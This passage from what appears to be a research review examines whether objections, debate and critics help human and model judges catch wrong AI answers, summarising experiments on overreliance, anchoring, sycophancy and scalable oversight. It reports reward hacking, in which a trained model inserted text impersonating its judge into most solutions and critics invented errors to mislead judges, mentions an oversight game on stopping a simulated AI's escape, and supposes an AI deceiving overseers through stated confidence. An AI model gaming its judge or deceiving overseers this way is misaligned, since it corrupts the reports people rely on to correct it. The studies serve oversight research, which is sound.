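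The hindsight experiments are a clean test of felt difficulty because they varied how many thoughts people listed, or whether they frowned, within a single experiment. But participants considered events whose outcomes they already knew, and didn't have to decide whether an AI was right. The experiments also don't show whether considering the opposite works better on easy questions than on hard ones.

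### When the question takes more work

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied the difficulty of the question itself in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. *AI Watchdog* cites the paper's five studies on the effort of checking an answer. The researchers argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answers are often choosing how much effort to spend. People can solve the problem themselves, check the AI's explanation or accept its answer, and they weigh the work each option takes against what they would gain by being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

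In the first study, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants saw only the suggestion, and half also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side.

Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Showing the path made no difference in the small mazes and no clear difference in the medium ones, but it reduced overreliance in the large ones. In an exploratory analysis, it also made people more accurate in the large mazes.

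On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the estimated reduction in overreliance was 0.2 for small mazes, 0.9 for medium mazes and 1.7 for large mazes. Only the reduction for large mazes was clearly above zero, and the margins of error overlap. The benefit may have grown steadily with maze size, or it may have appeared only in the largest mazes.

Further studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue at the point where the path crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. In a study with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

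These studies tested explanations, not counter-arguments. But a path that visibly crosses a wall works like a good objection, because it shows the judge an error they can confirm. A long objection that the judge has to trace step by step is more like the written directions, and might help as little.

Management research offers less evidence on this point. Cosier compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry at three levels of goal difficulty and in three decision contexts, and found no significant difference between the techniques overall. Goal difficulty significantly affected decision quality only after Cosier divided participants by how relevant and meaningful they found the goals. An effect that appears only in subgroups is weak evidence. Goal difficulty also usually means how demanding a target is, which is different from how hard a problem is to solve.

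Schwenk found that dialectical inquiry had no advantage over expert advice on ill-structured tasks, but this finding comes from comparing separate experiments that differed in more than task structure.

### When the AI knows more than the judge

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether more time and internet access could make up for a judge's ignorance. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

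Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of the word for "cry". Nobody argued that GPT-4's answer was wrong, so the study tested research guidance rather than a counter-argument.

The guidance, a list of suggested questions, didn't help. People who received it got 73% of their answers right, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Copying GPT-4 would have scored 75%. The guidance also made people move less toward GPT-4's right answers but no less toward its wrong ones, so if anything it made them worse at telling the two apart. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

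In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. Someone checking the AI's "no" about the house sale would quickly confirm that a contract for land normally has to be in writing, but that doesn't settle whether this buyer is an exception.

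The researchers changed the instructions and payments partway through. In the first wave, participants with the list did significantly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). In the second, the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer to most of the questions, and the difference disappeared. That wave had only 39 people, too few to tell whether the money was the reason.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, but this evidence is only suggestive because the group had just ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random.

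### Knowledge the AI lacks

An earlier experiment gave more encouraging results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered questions better than either the model alone or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out why.

On the factual questions, people who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and people who answered wrongly sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Careful cross-examination should have produced the opposite pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model. On questions about long passages, the number of messages made no difference.

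People probably ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong anyway, so long conversations don't necessarily make people less accurate. If the reanalysis is right about the strategy, much of the benefit came from knowledge the model didn't have.

That kind of benefit shrinks as models improve. Suppose a person knows for certain the answers to 20% of the questions and defers to the AI on the rest, and the AI is equally accurate on both sets. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the two together score 80%, 5 points more than the AI alone. If it is right 95% of the time, they score 96%, a gain of 1 point. If the AI correctly answers every question the person can, there is no gain.

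### Measuring the gap in ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind in ability. Language models of different abilities played four games in which one side tried to deceive and the other tried to prevent it. In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the two debaters were its opponents.

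They rated the models with the Elo system, which chess players use. The probability that the overseer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

so an overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model had a separate rating for each role in each game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

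On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models judged debates better, but debates were no harder to judge when the debaters were more capable. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a competent judge may remain effective against very persuasive debaters. The results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth set the judges' capability made little difference.

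They then used the fitted ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing for a chain of intermediate overseers where that would help. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games, which included finding malicious code and stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Debate's lead is mostly due to chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

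Recchia and colleagues also point out that Engels and colleagues kept the debated questions equally hard throughout, so the more able judges may simply have known more of the answers. To find out whether these judges are better at evaluating arguments, researchers would have to give them harder questions.

### When a critic is useful to a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues used problems that the judge often couldn't solve. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a copy of that model acted as the critic. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much debate improved the judge's verdicts over hearing only from the proposer. The improvement is in *macro-F1*, a score that weights identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

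| Problems | Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1 point, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | None |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14 points |
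| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 16 points |

The gap in problem-solving ability between the stronger model and the judge doesn't predict how much debate helps the judge. The gap was about 9 points in both of the first two rows, but debate clearly helped only one of the judges. The judges who could solve the fewest problems gained the most.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising right and wrong answers, and only when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When gpt-oss-20B reached correct verdicts, it had checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 78% of cases, with or without a critic.

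Both conditions held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters more. The logic puzzles also differed from the code problems in several ways. Each puzzle gives examples of grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, so a judge who can't find the rule can still test a proposed one against the examples. Like the large mazes, the puzzles were hard to solve but fairly easy to check.

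### Expert-level questions

An objection is much harder to check when it depends on specialist knowledge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 cases from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. In each case, two stronger models had given different answers and exactly one was right. A weaker model then had to decide which answer was right.

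In the debates, each of the two stronger models had to defend its first answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. The researchers also tested double consultancy.

Overall, judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% of the time with debate, but the results differed widely between question sets. The table averages the results for two judges and two pairs of stronger models.

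| Questions | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better of the two stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% | 62% |

Humanity's Last Exam was the hardest of the three for the models then available. Compared with double consultancy, debate was about 1 point better on GPQA, 7 points worse on SuperGPQA and 17 points worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Disagreement resolution went from 15 points better to 6 points worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that on very complex questions, the effort of following a long exchange may outweigh its benefits. GPQA was the only one of the three on which any procedure beat copying the better of the two stronger models.

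Even the successes involved little oversight. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, so the procedure was about as accurate as the models' joint conclusion. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, but if two models agreed on a falsehood, a judge like this would almost certainly accept it.

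The best procedure also depended on the judge. With one pair of stronger models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was about 3 points better for the more capable ones. This supports the idea that a judge needs some competence before it can use an argument between experts.

### Do the gains peak at middling difficulty?

Challenging an AI's answer plausibly helps most on moderately hard questions, because the judge notices the AI's mistake without help on an easy question and can't tell a sound objection from a bad one on a very hard question. Let s be the probability that a judge rejects a wrong answer without help, and v the probability that the judge rejects it after hearing a good objection. The gain on wrong answers is v − s. It is close to zero when both probabilities are high and when both are low, so it should be largest somewhere in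 between.

This is an inference, since none of these studies found both a rise and a fall in the benefit within the same experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied difficulty within one experiment, but the benefit was still growing in their largest mazes. Jiang and colleagues found smaller gains on harder questions, but their question sets also differed in subject matter. Elasky and colleagues' pairings differed in both the models and the problems, and Recchia and colleagues didn't vary difficulty at all.

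The mazes and the expert questions get harder in different ways, so the rise in gains on one and the fall on the other can't be combined into a single peak. Enlarging a maze makes it harder to solve, but a path through a wall stays easy to spot. A harder chemistry question is usually harder both to answer and to check. The results fit better with two separate tendencies, in which gains grow as questions become harder to solve and shrink as objections become harder to check. Gains would then peak only where both kinds of difficulty increase together, as they often do in law and medicine.

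People who are unsure may gain the most from hearing an objection. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with people, debate improved accuracy by about 4 points more among those who had been less confident beforehand, though the difference was not significant. Rahman and colleagues' debates also corrected a larger share of low-confidence mistakes than of high-confidence ones. But confidence is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since people can be very sure of a wrong answer to a hard question.

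The AI's accuracy also matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept it at 80% for mazes of every size, but an AI usually makes more mistakes on harder questions, which lowers the break-even ratio. The technique in the earlier example gains 12 points when the AI is wrong and loses 3 when it is right. It would lower overall accuracy on easy questions if the AI gets 95% of them right, but raise it by 3 points on hard questions where the AI is right 60% of the time.

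Judges may not respond to the technique in the same way on easy and hard questions. If hard questions make bad objections as convincing as good ones, judges will also reject more right answers. Whether that happens depends on what the judge has to check to assess the objection. In a question about an oral land sale, a non-expert couldn't have discovered the exception for buyers who have paid, moved in and made improvements. But once an opponent has stated it accurately, the judge can see that it may apply to a buyer who rebuilt the kitchen and not to one who only shook hands.

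## When the judge is a language model

Developers already use language models to rate other models' answers during training, so it matters whether techniques designed for people also work on models. Consider-the-opposite relies on the judge having relevant knowledge it hasn't used, which may be even more true of language models than of people. For example, a model checking the AI's "no" about the oral house sale was probably trained on text about the exception for buyers who have moved in.

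### Anchored models

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a forecasting game. One question was how warm it would be in Ottawa on Sunday at 1 pm. The prompt usually included a relevant fact, such as the temperature a week earlier (68°F). In some runs it also included an anchor, in this case one player's prediction of 60°F or another's of 76°F.

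GPT-4's answers differed by an average of 45% of the distance between the low and high anchors, compared with 61% for people in an earlier study of the same questions. The anchors moved the two stronger models more consistently than GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers varied more at random. Predictions from other forecasters had the most reliable effect, so Lou and Sun tried four remedies on the 12 questions that used them. Their figures imply these averages for GPT-4:

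| Instruction | Gap between answers, as a share of the gap between predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Reason step by step | 89% |
| State principles first | 92% |
| Ignore the expert's prediction | 89% |
| Reflect on the reasoning and correct it | 87% |

None of the instructions helped noticeably, probably because none of them asked for anything that pointed away from the anchor, so the model could reason at length and still start from the same number. The instruction to ignore the prediction resembles the warnings that fail with people. However, a forecaster's prediction is evidence about the weather, and a model with little else to go on has reason to use it unless told not to.

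Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better. On the question whose figures match the Ottawa example, GPT-4 averaged 60.9 or 75.7, depending on which prediction it saw, when it saw only one and reasoned step by step. It averaged 68.5 when it saw both. On 8 of the 12 questions, the two predictions lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, and its answer after seeing both was close to that original answer. On the other 4, both predictions lay on the same side, and seeing both still moved GPT-4 away from its original answer. On one of these, it answered 6 without the predictions and 10 with both.

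Lou and Sun treated GPT-4's answer without predictions as unbiased, but they didn't compare it with what happened. In the Ottawa example, that answer was the previous Sunday's temperature, which may also have been an anchor. Showing GPT-4 both sides therefore brought its answers closer to those it gave without predictions, but we can't tell whether they were more accurate. Someone checking a single AI estimate also can't be sure of finding a second number on the other side of the truth.

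More recent models still show the bias. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open-source models, though the effects varied widely in size. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on management decisions from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). In one example from the benchmark, a marketing manager must decide what percentage of a budget to spend on promotion. The anchored version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

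Anchors shifted all seven models' answers toward the anchor number, by an average of 16% of the answer scale. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than similar models that didn't, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Telling the models to restate every number in the question reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = .057).

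Kraishan also found that the models reacted to the framing of a choice in the opposite direction from people. All seven also leaned the opposite way on questions designed to elicit confirmation bias, but there were only five questions, so this result could be chance. A remedy that pushes people back toward neutral could push a model with the reversed bias further from it.

### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

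Neither Lou and Sun nor Kraishan asked a model for reasons against its answer. Hills (2025) came closer by replying to ChatGPT's answers with the paper's title, "Could you be wrong?" Hills argues that a model can evaluate information only once it is in the text, so someone has to prompt it to write the objections it could make.

The paper presents three cases. In the first, ChatGPT had to assign words to "Sara" or "John". It gave Sara "home" and "children" and John "salary" and "career". After the follow-up question, it said that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. In the second, ChatGPT answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented to see whether models would admit ignorance. It chose one of the patients described, though "I don't know or cannot answer" was an option. After the follow-up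 question, it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional.

In the third case, Hills asked ChatGPT to describe the "too much choice effect", the idea that people with more options find it harder to choose and are less satisfied. ChatGPT described a famous jam experiment and left out the evidence against the effect. When asked whether it could be wrong, it mentioned failed replications, publication bias and critical meta-analyses. Although one meta-analysis of 50 experiments had put the average effect at virtually zero, ChatGPT concluded that the effect was real under certain conditions.

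Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and got comparable results from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. The disclosures were useful, particularly in the third case, where a reader would learn about a dispute they could look up. But Hills didn't measure accuracy, and all three first answers had a known flaw. To find out whether the question helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, someone would have to ask it after correct answers too. A model can truthfully say "Yes, I could be wrong" about almost any answer, and if it lists equally worrying reasons after right and wrong ones, it has only become more hedged.

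Models' ordinary hedging is a poor guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged unprompted on 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedging scored 0.56 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hedging that follows a direct question might be more informative, but Hills's cases can't show that.

### An empty challenge and a named answer

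Other experiments have also challenged correct answers. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) replied "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" to four models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some models abandoned correct answers under this pressure, while others strongly resisted it. The models' initial accuracy did not explain the difference.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared disagreement that offered no alternative answer with disagreement that named one, using short factual questions and mostly small open models. When the user wrote only "I think that's wrong", models often gave up correct answers but almost never corrected wrong ones. When the user named an answer, models tended to adopt it, whether it was right or wrong.

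Tran examined 81 wrong answers that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had repeated when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. A retrieved sentence corrected at least 67% if it contained the answer and at most 16% if it didn't.

This is discouraging for consider-the-opposite, which doesn't supply an alternative answer. But Tran's users told the model it was wrong and did not ask it for reasons, so the result may not apply. Devil's advocacy also carries a risk. If a named alternative sways a judge whether or not it is right, the advocate will cause mistakes as well as correct them. These small models may have lacked the knowledge to do better, and larger models may be harder to sway.

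### Debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same kind of debates that had helped their human participants. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 again argued for a true and a false statement. The table shows the judges' accuracy when the researchers hadn't told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
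| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but its accuracy also fell with a single consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). This suggests that persuasive text can lead the model away from answers it would otherwise get right, whether the text comes from one side or both.

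Most of these judges had little to gain from debate. The facts were probably in their training data, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human participants began at 41%, so almost any relevant information could help them. Gemma had more room to improve but seems to have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

The judges were also told to start from a true or false general belief. When the belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures may reflect how the models follow instructions more than how they change their minds, because the judges were told both to respond from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were good enough.

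### Panels of judges

Discussion among several model judges can make their verdicts less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, in which one or two copies had the false belief. The copies read a debate and then discussed it. When they had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). In panels that began with a correct majority, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The averages imply that panels with a wrong majority improved by only about a point, from roughly 5% to 6%.

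In panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority often gave way, and correct ones did so more often than incorrect ones:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who switched | Incorrect minority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

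In the uniform panels, correct judges in the minority gave in more often than incorrect ones, even though they were more confident. This seems to count against the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more rigidly.

Mixing the models reversed the pattern. In mixed panels of seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). The contrast between uniform and mixed panels was significant only with seven judges. The mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. Still, copies of one model are a poor source of authentic dissent because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

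### Critics whose objections can be checked

Elasky and colleagues got better results on code and logic problems, where debate improved the verdicts of three judges out of five. With a critic added, those three judges accepted a share of wrong answers that was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and they rejected about the same share of right answers. That improvement would pass the break-even test for all but the most accurate AIs.

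Two of the three judges had been accepting too many answers, and the critic mainly helped them reject wrong ones. The third, Claude Opus 4.5, had been rejecting too many right answers, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them. Opus would have done worse with a critic that only made judges more suspicious.

Several differences could explain why these judges fared better than Carro's. The critic could agree with the proposed answer, so an objection was a sign that something might be wrong. When critics erred, they mostly approved wrong answers and seldom invented faults in right ones. In Carro's debates, one side always had to defend a falsehood. (Kenton's 2024 debates, in which a second argument cost judges some right answers, also assigned the opponent its side.)

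The objections were also easier to test. A critic could name an input that would make a program fail, or an example that a proposed rule got wrong, and the judge could work through it. A judge reading about a 1970s aviation policy could only compare a claim with what it had learned in training. On the code problems, adding a second independent consultant did not bring results up to the level of debate, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

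The two papers also use different baselines. Carro and colleagues compare a judge with its own earlier answer, and Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. A critic could make a judge more accurate than it would be after consultancy, but still less accurate than if it had read no arguments.

### Verdicts and training rewards

Elasky and colleagues were interested in using verdicts as training rewards, but they didn't train a model. That matters because a model in training can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes (*reward hacking*). A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of answers at first may wrongly accept far more once the model has learned to produce the kind of answer the judge gets wrong.

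Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a smaller Gemini model as judge. One version of the training had no critic. In the other, a copy of the model criticised each solution and was rewarded according to the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

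Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, it had learned to insert text impersonating the judge or a critic into about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not decline afterward. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the rewards. Outside mathematics, developers often cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so avoiding the decline may matter more than the two-point higher peak.

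The critic also exploited the judge. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers penalised length. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Prompting made little difference. An instruction to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect because attacking them earned more reward, and late in training the critic rarely conceded.

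A critic can make verdicts worse and still be useful in training. When the researchers weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed them. The verdicts got worse, but the solutions improved about as much as with an ordinary critic, perhaps because solving the problem was still the easiest way to win. That improvement would not have helped someone relying on one of those verdicts to accept or reject an answer.

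Rebuttals also seem to help some judges more than others. They did not measurably improve Elasky's verdicts or training with the standard judge, but they helped when the judge was too weak to solve the problems itself.

### Writing an objection and finding one

If a person who knows the law looks for an objection to the AI's "no" and can't find one, that is some evidence that the answer is right. A language model asked for an objection will nearly always produce a fluent one, whether the answer is right or wrong. The objection is therefore useful only if the model checks its content, as a judge must do with an appointed advocate's argument.

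A model may also respond differently from a person after writing an objection, because the objection becomes part of the text from which it produces its next answer, much like an argument from a user. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice. They also favoured their first choice when they could see it. When the researchers hid that choice and supplied opposing advice, the models changed their answers up to 85% of the time.

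That advice came from another model, so we can only guess that objections the judge writes itself have the same effect. If they do, a developer could make the same objection persuasive or ineffective by showing the judge its first answer or hiding it. A developer can't do this with a human judge, because nobody can erase a person's memory of their first answer.

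## Challenging every answer or only some

An organisation could have a language model object to every answer a judge sees. The simplest argument for this is that nobody knows beforehand which answers are wrong. If the model challenges only the answers that look doubtful, it will miss wrong answers that look certain, and a judge is unlikely to catch those without help.

This argument is stronger when the answers come from language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that current models often write confidently by default and can't reliably express uncertainty, so people can mistake a polished answer for a reliable one. The AI's "no" about the house sale, which rests on a well-known rule, may sound just as certain in the rebuilt kitchen case as in the handshake case.

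The argument for challenging only some answers starts from the break-even ratio, which rises steeply with the AI's accuracy. If nearly all the answers are right, a small loss on each right answer can outweigh a large gain on the few that are wrong.

### One thousand answers

Suppose an AI gets 95% of 1,000 answers right, and a challenge raises the judge's accuracy by 15 points on wrong answers and lowers it by 2 points on right ones. The gain is 7.5 times the loss, a better ratio than most of the experiments found. But challenging every answer adds 7.5 correct decisions on the wrong answers (15% of 50) and removes 19 on the right ones (2% of 950), which leaves the judge with 11.5 fewer correct decisions than with no challenges.

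Suppose that some signal, such as the AI's confidence, flags 100 answers that contain 30 of the 50 errors. Challenging only those answers saves 4.5 decisions and loses 1.4, a net gain of 3.1. The table shows how much the net gain depends on the flag.

| Answers challenged | Errors among them | Decisions saved | Decisions lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 7.5 | 19 | −11.5 |
| 100 chosen at random | 5 | 0.75 | 1.9 | −1.15 |
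| 100 flagged, weak flag | 12 | 1.8 | 1.76 | +0.04 |
| 100 flagged, good flag | 30 | 4.5 | 1.4 | +3.1 |
| 50 flagged, perfect flag | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | +7.5 |

If q is the probability that an answer is wrong, g the gain and l the loss, a challenge to that answer helps on average only when

q > l/(g + l)

With a gain of 15 points and a loss of 2, the threshold is 2/17, or about 12%.

Some real signals pass this test. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking data, about 40% of the sentences with low AI confidence were wrong. Those sentences made up 15% of the total and contained about 47% of the AI's errors, so a flag based on confidence would have been well worth using, though it would have missed more than half of the errors. Models' spontaneous hedging is a worse signal. At the rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, it would flag about 117 of the 1,000 answers, and only 12 or 13 of those would be wrong,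 which is just under the threshold.

The choice also depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Extending the challenge from the 100 well-flagged answers to the other 900 would stop people from accepting 3 more wrong answers but lead them to reject 17.6 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least about six times as much damage as rejecting a right one, which may be true of drug doses but probably not of film reviews.

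This arithmetic assumes that judges treat unflagged answers as they did before, but the absence of a challenge might reassure them. That reassurance would usually be justified, since 880 of the 900 unflagged answers are correct, but it would make judges even less likely to notice the 20 errors. An AI that deliberately deceived its overseers could also state high confidence in exactly the answers where it was lying.

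One partial solution is to send a random sample of the unflagged answers to an expert, which would show how many errors the flag misses. The sample would have to be large, because if 900 answers contained 20 errors, a sample of 100 would include only about two of them.

### Challenging people when they trust the AI most

A flag can also mark cases where the judge, rather than the AI, is likely to go wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people reasons against the AI's answer when their trust in it was high and reasons for the answer when their trust was low.

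Laypeople with degrees answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for fictitious patients. On their own, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version of the science task where it overstated its confidence. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

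These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed a counter-explanation only when the last rating was above 8. GPT-4o wrote each one to endorse the AI's answer but give one or two reasons it might be wrong. In one, it supported a diagnosis of acute laryngitis in a seven-year-old but noted that pain around the right tonsil might suggest a more localised infection. Participants in other groups saw a supporting explanation instead when the last rating was below 5.

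When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI, and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19% to 36%, so in at least one setting people must also have rejected fewer right answers and hadn't just become more suspicious. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%.

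The combination also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. The table covers problems on which the person and the model initially disagreed. Each group had 30 people.

| | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong answers, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Rejected right answers, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final accuracy, high or low trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

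Another group in this research saw a counter-explanation with every answer, and benefited less than the group that saw them selectively. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

That is the best available evidence for selective challenge, but the high-trust moments in the two groups may not be comparable, because the challenges themselves could change people's trust. Someone who still rated the AI above 8 after reading an objection to every answer was probably unusually trusting. The groups were also small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each.

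On the science questions, making people wait ten seconds when their trust was high also improved their reliance and accuracy, so some of the counter-explanations' effect may come from slowing people down. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

The method would be hard to use elsewhere. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which few people checking an AI's work do, and they repeatedly reported their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of the interaction instead of asking participants. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of relevant moments a method finds with the share of the moments it flags that are relevant.

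High trust can also be deserved. Most people should trust an AI that is right 95% of the time, so flagging answers for challenge whenever trust is high would flag nearly all of them. Trust is a useful signal mainly when it exceeds what the AI's record supports, as Srinivasan and Thomason recognise.

### Learning when to show the AI's answer

Developers can train a system to choose what help to give instead of fixing a threshold by hand. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) did this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn the highest total reward over time.

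The task was to pick the better of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person, given details such as age, health and goals. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, yoga and pilates were better than running and skipping. The system could give no help, or it could show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a button that revealed the recommendation.

The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help at random and recorded the results. From those data, the system learned which kind worked best given the AI's uncertainty, the person's knowledge and their *need for cognition*, meaning how much they enjoy thinking. The researchers designed one version to help people make correct decisions and another to teach them to decide well without AI.

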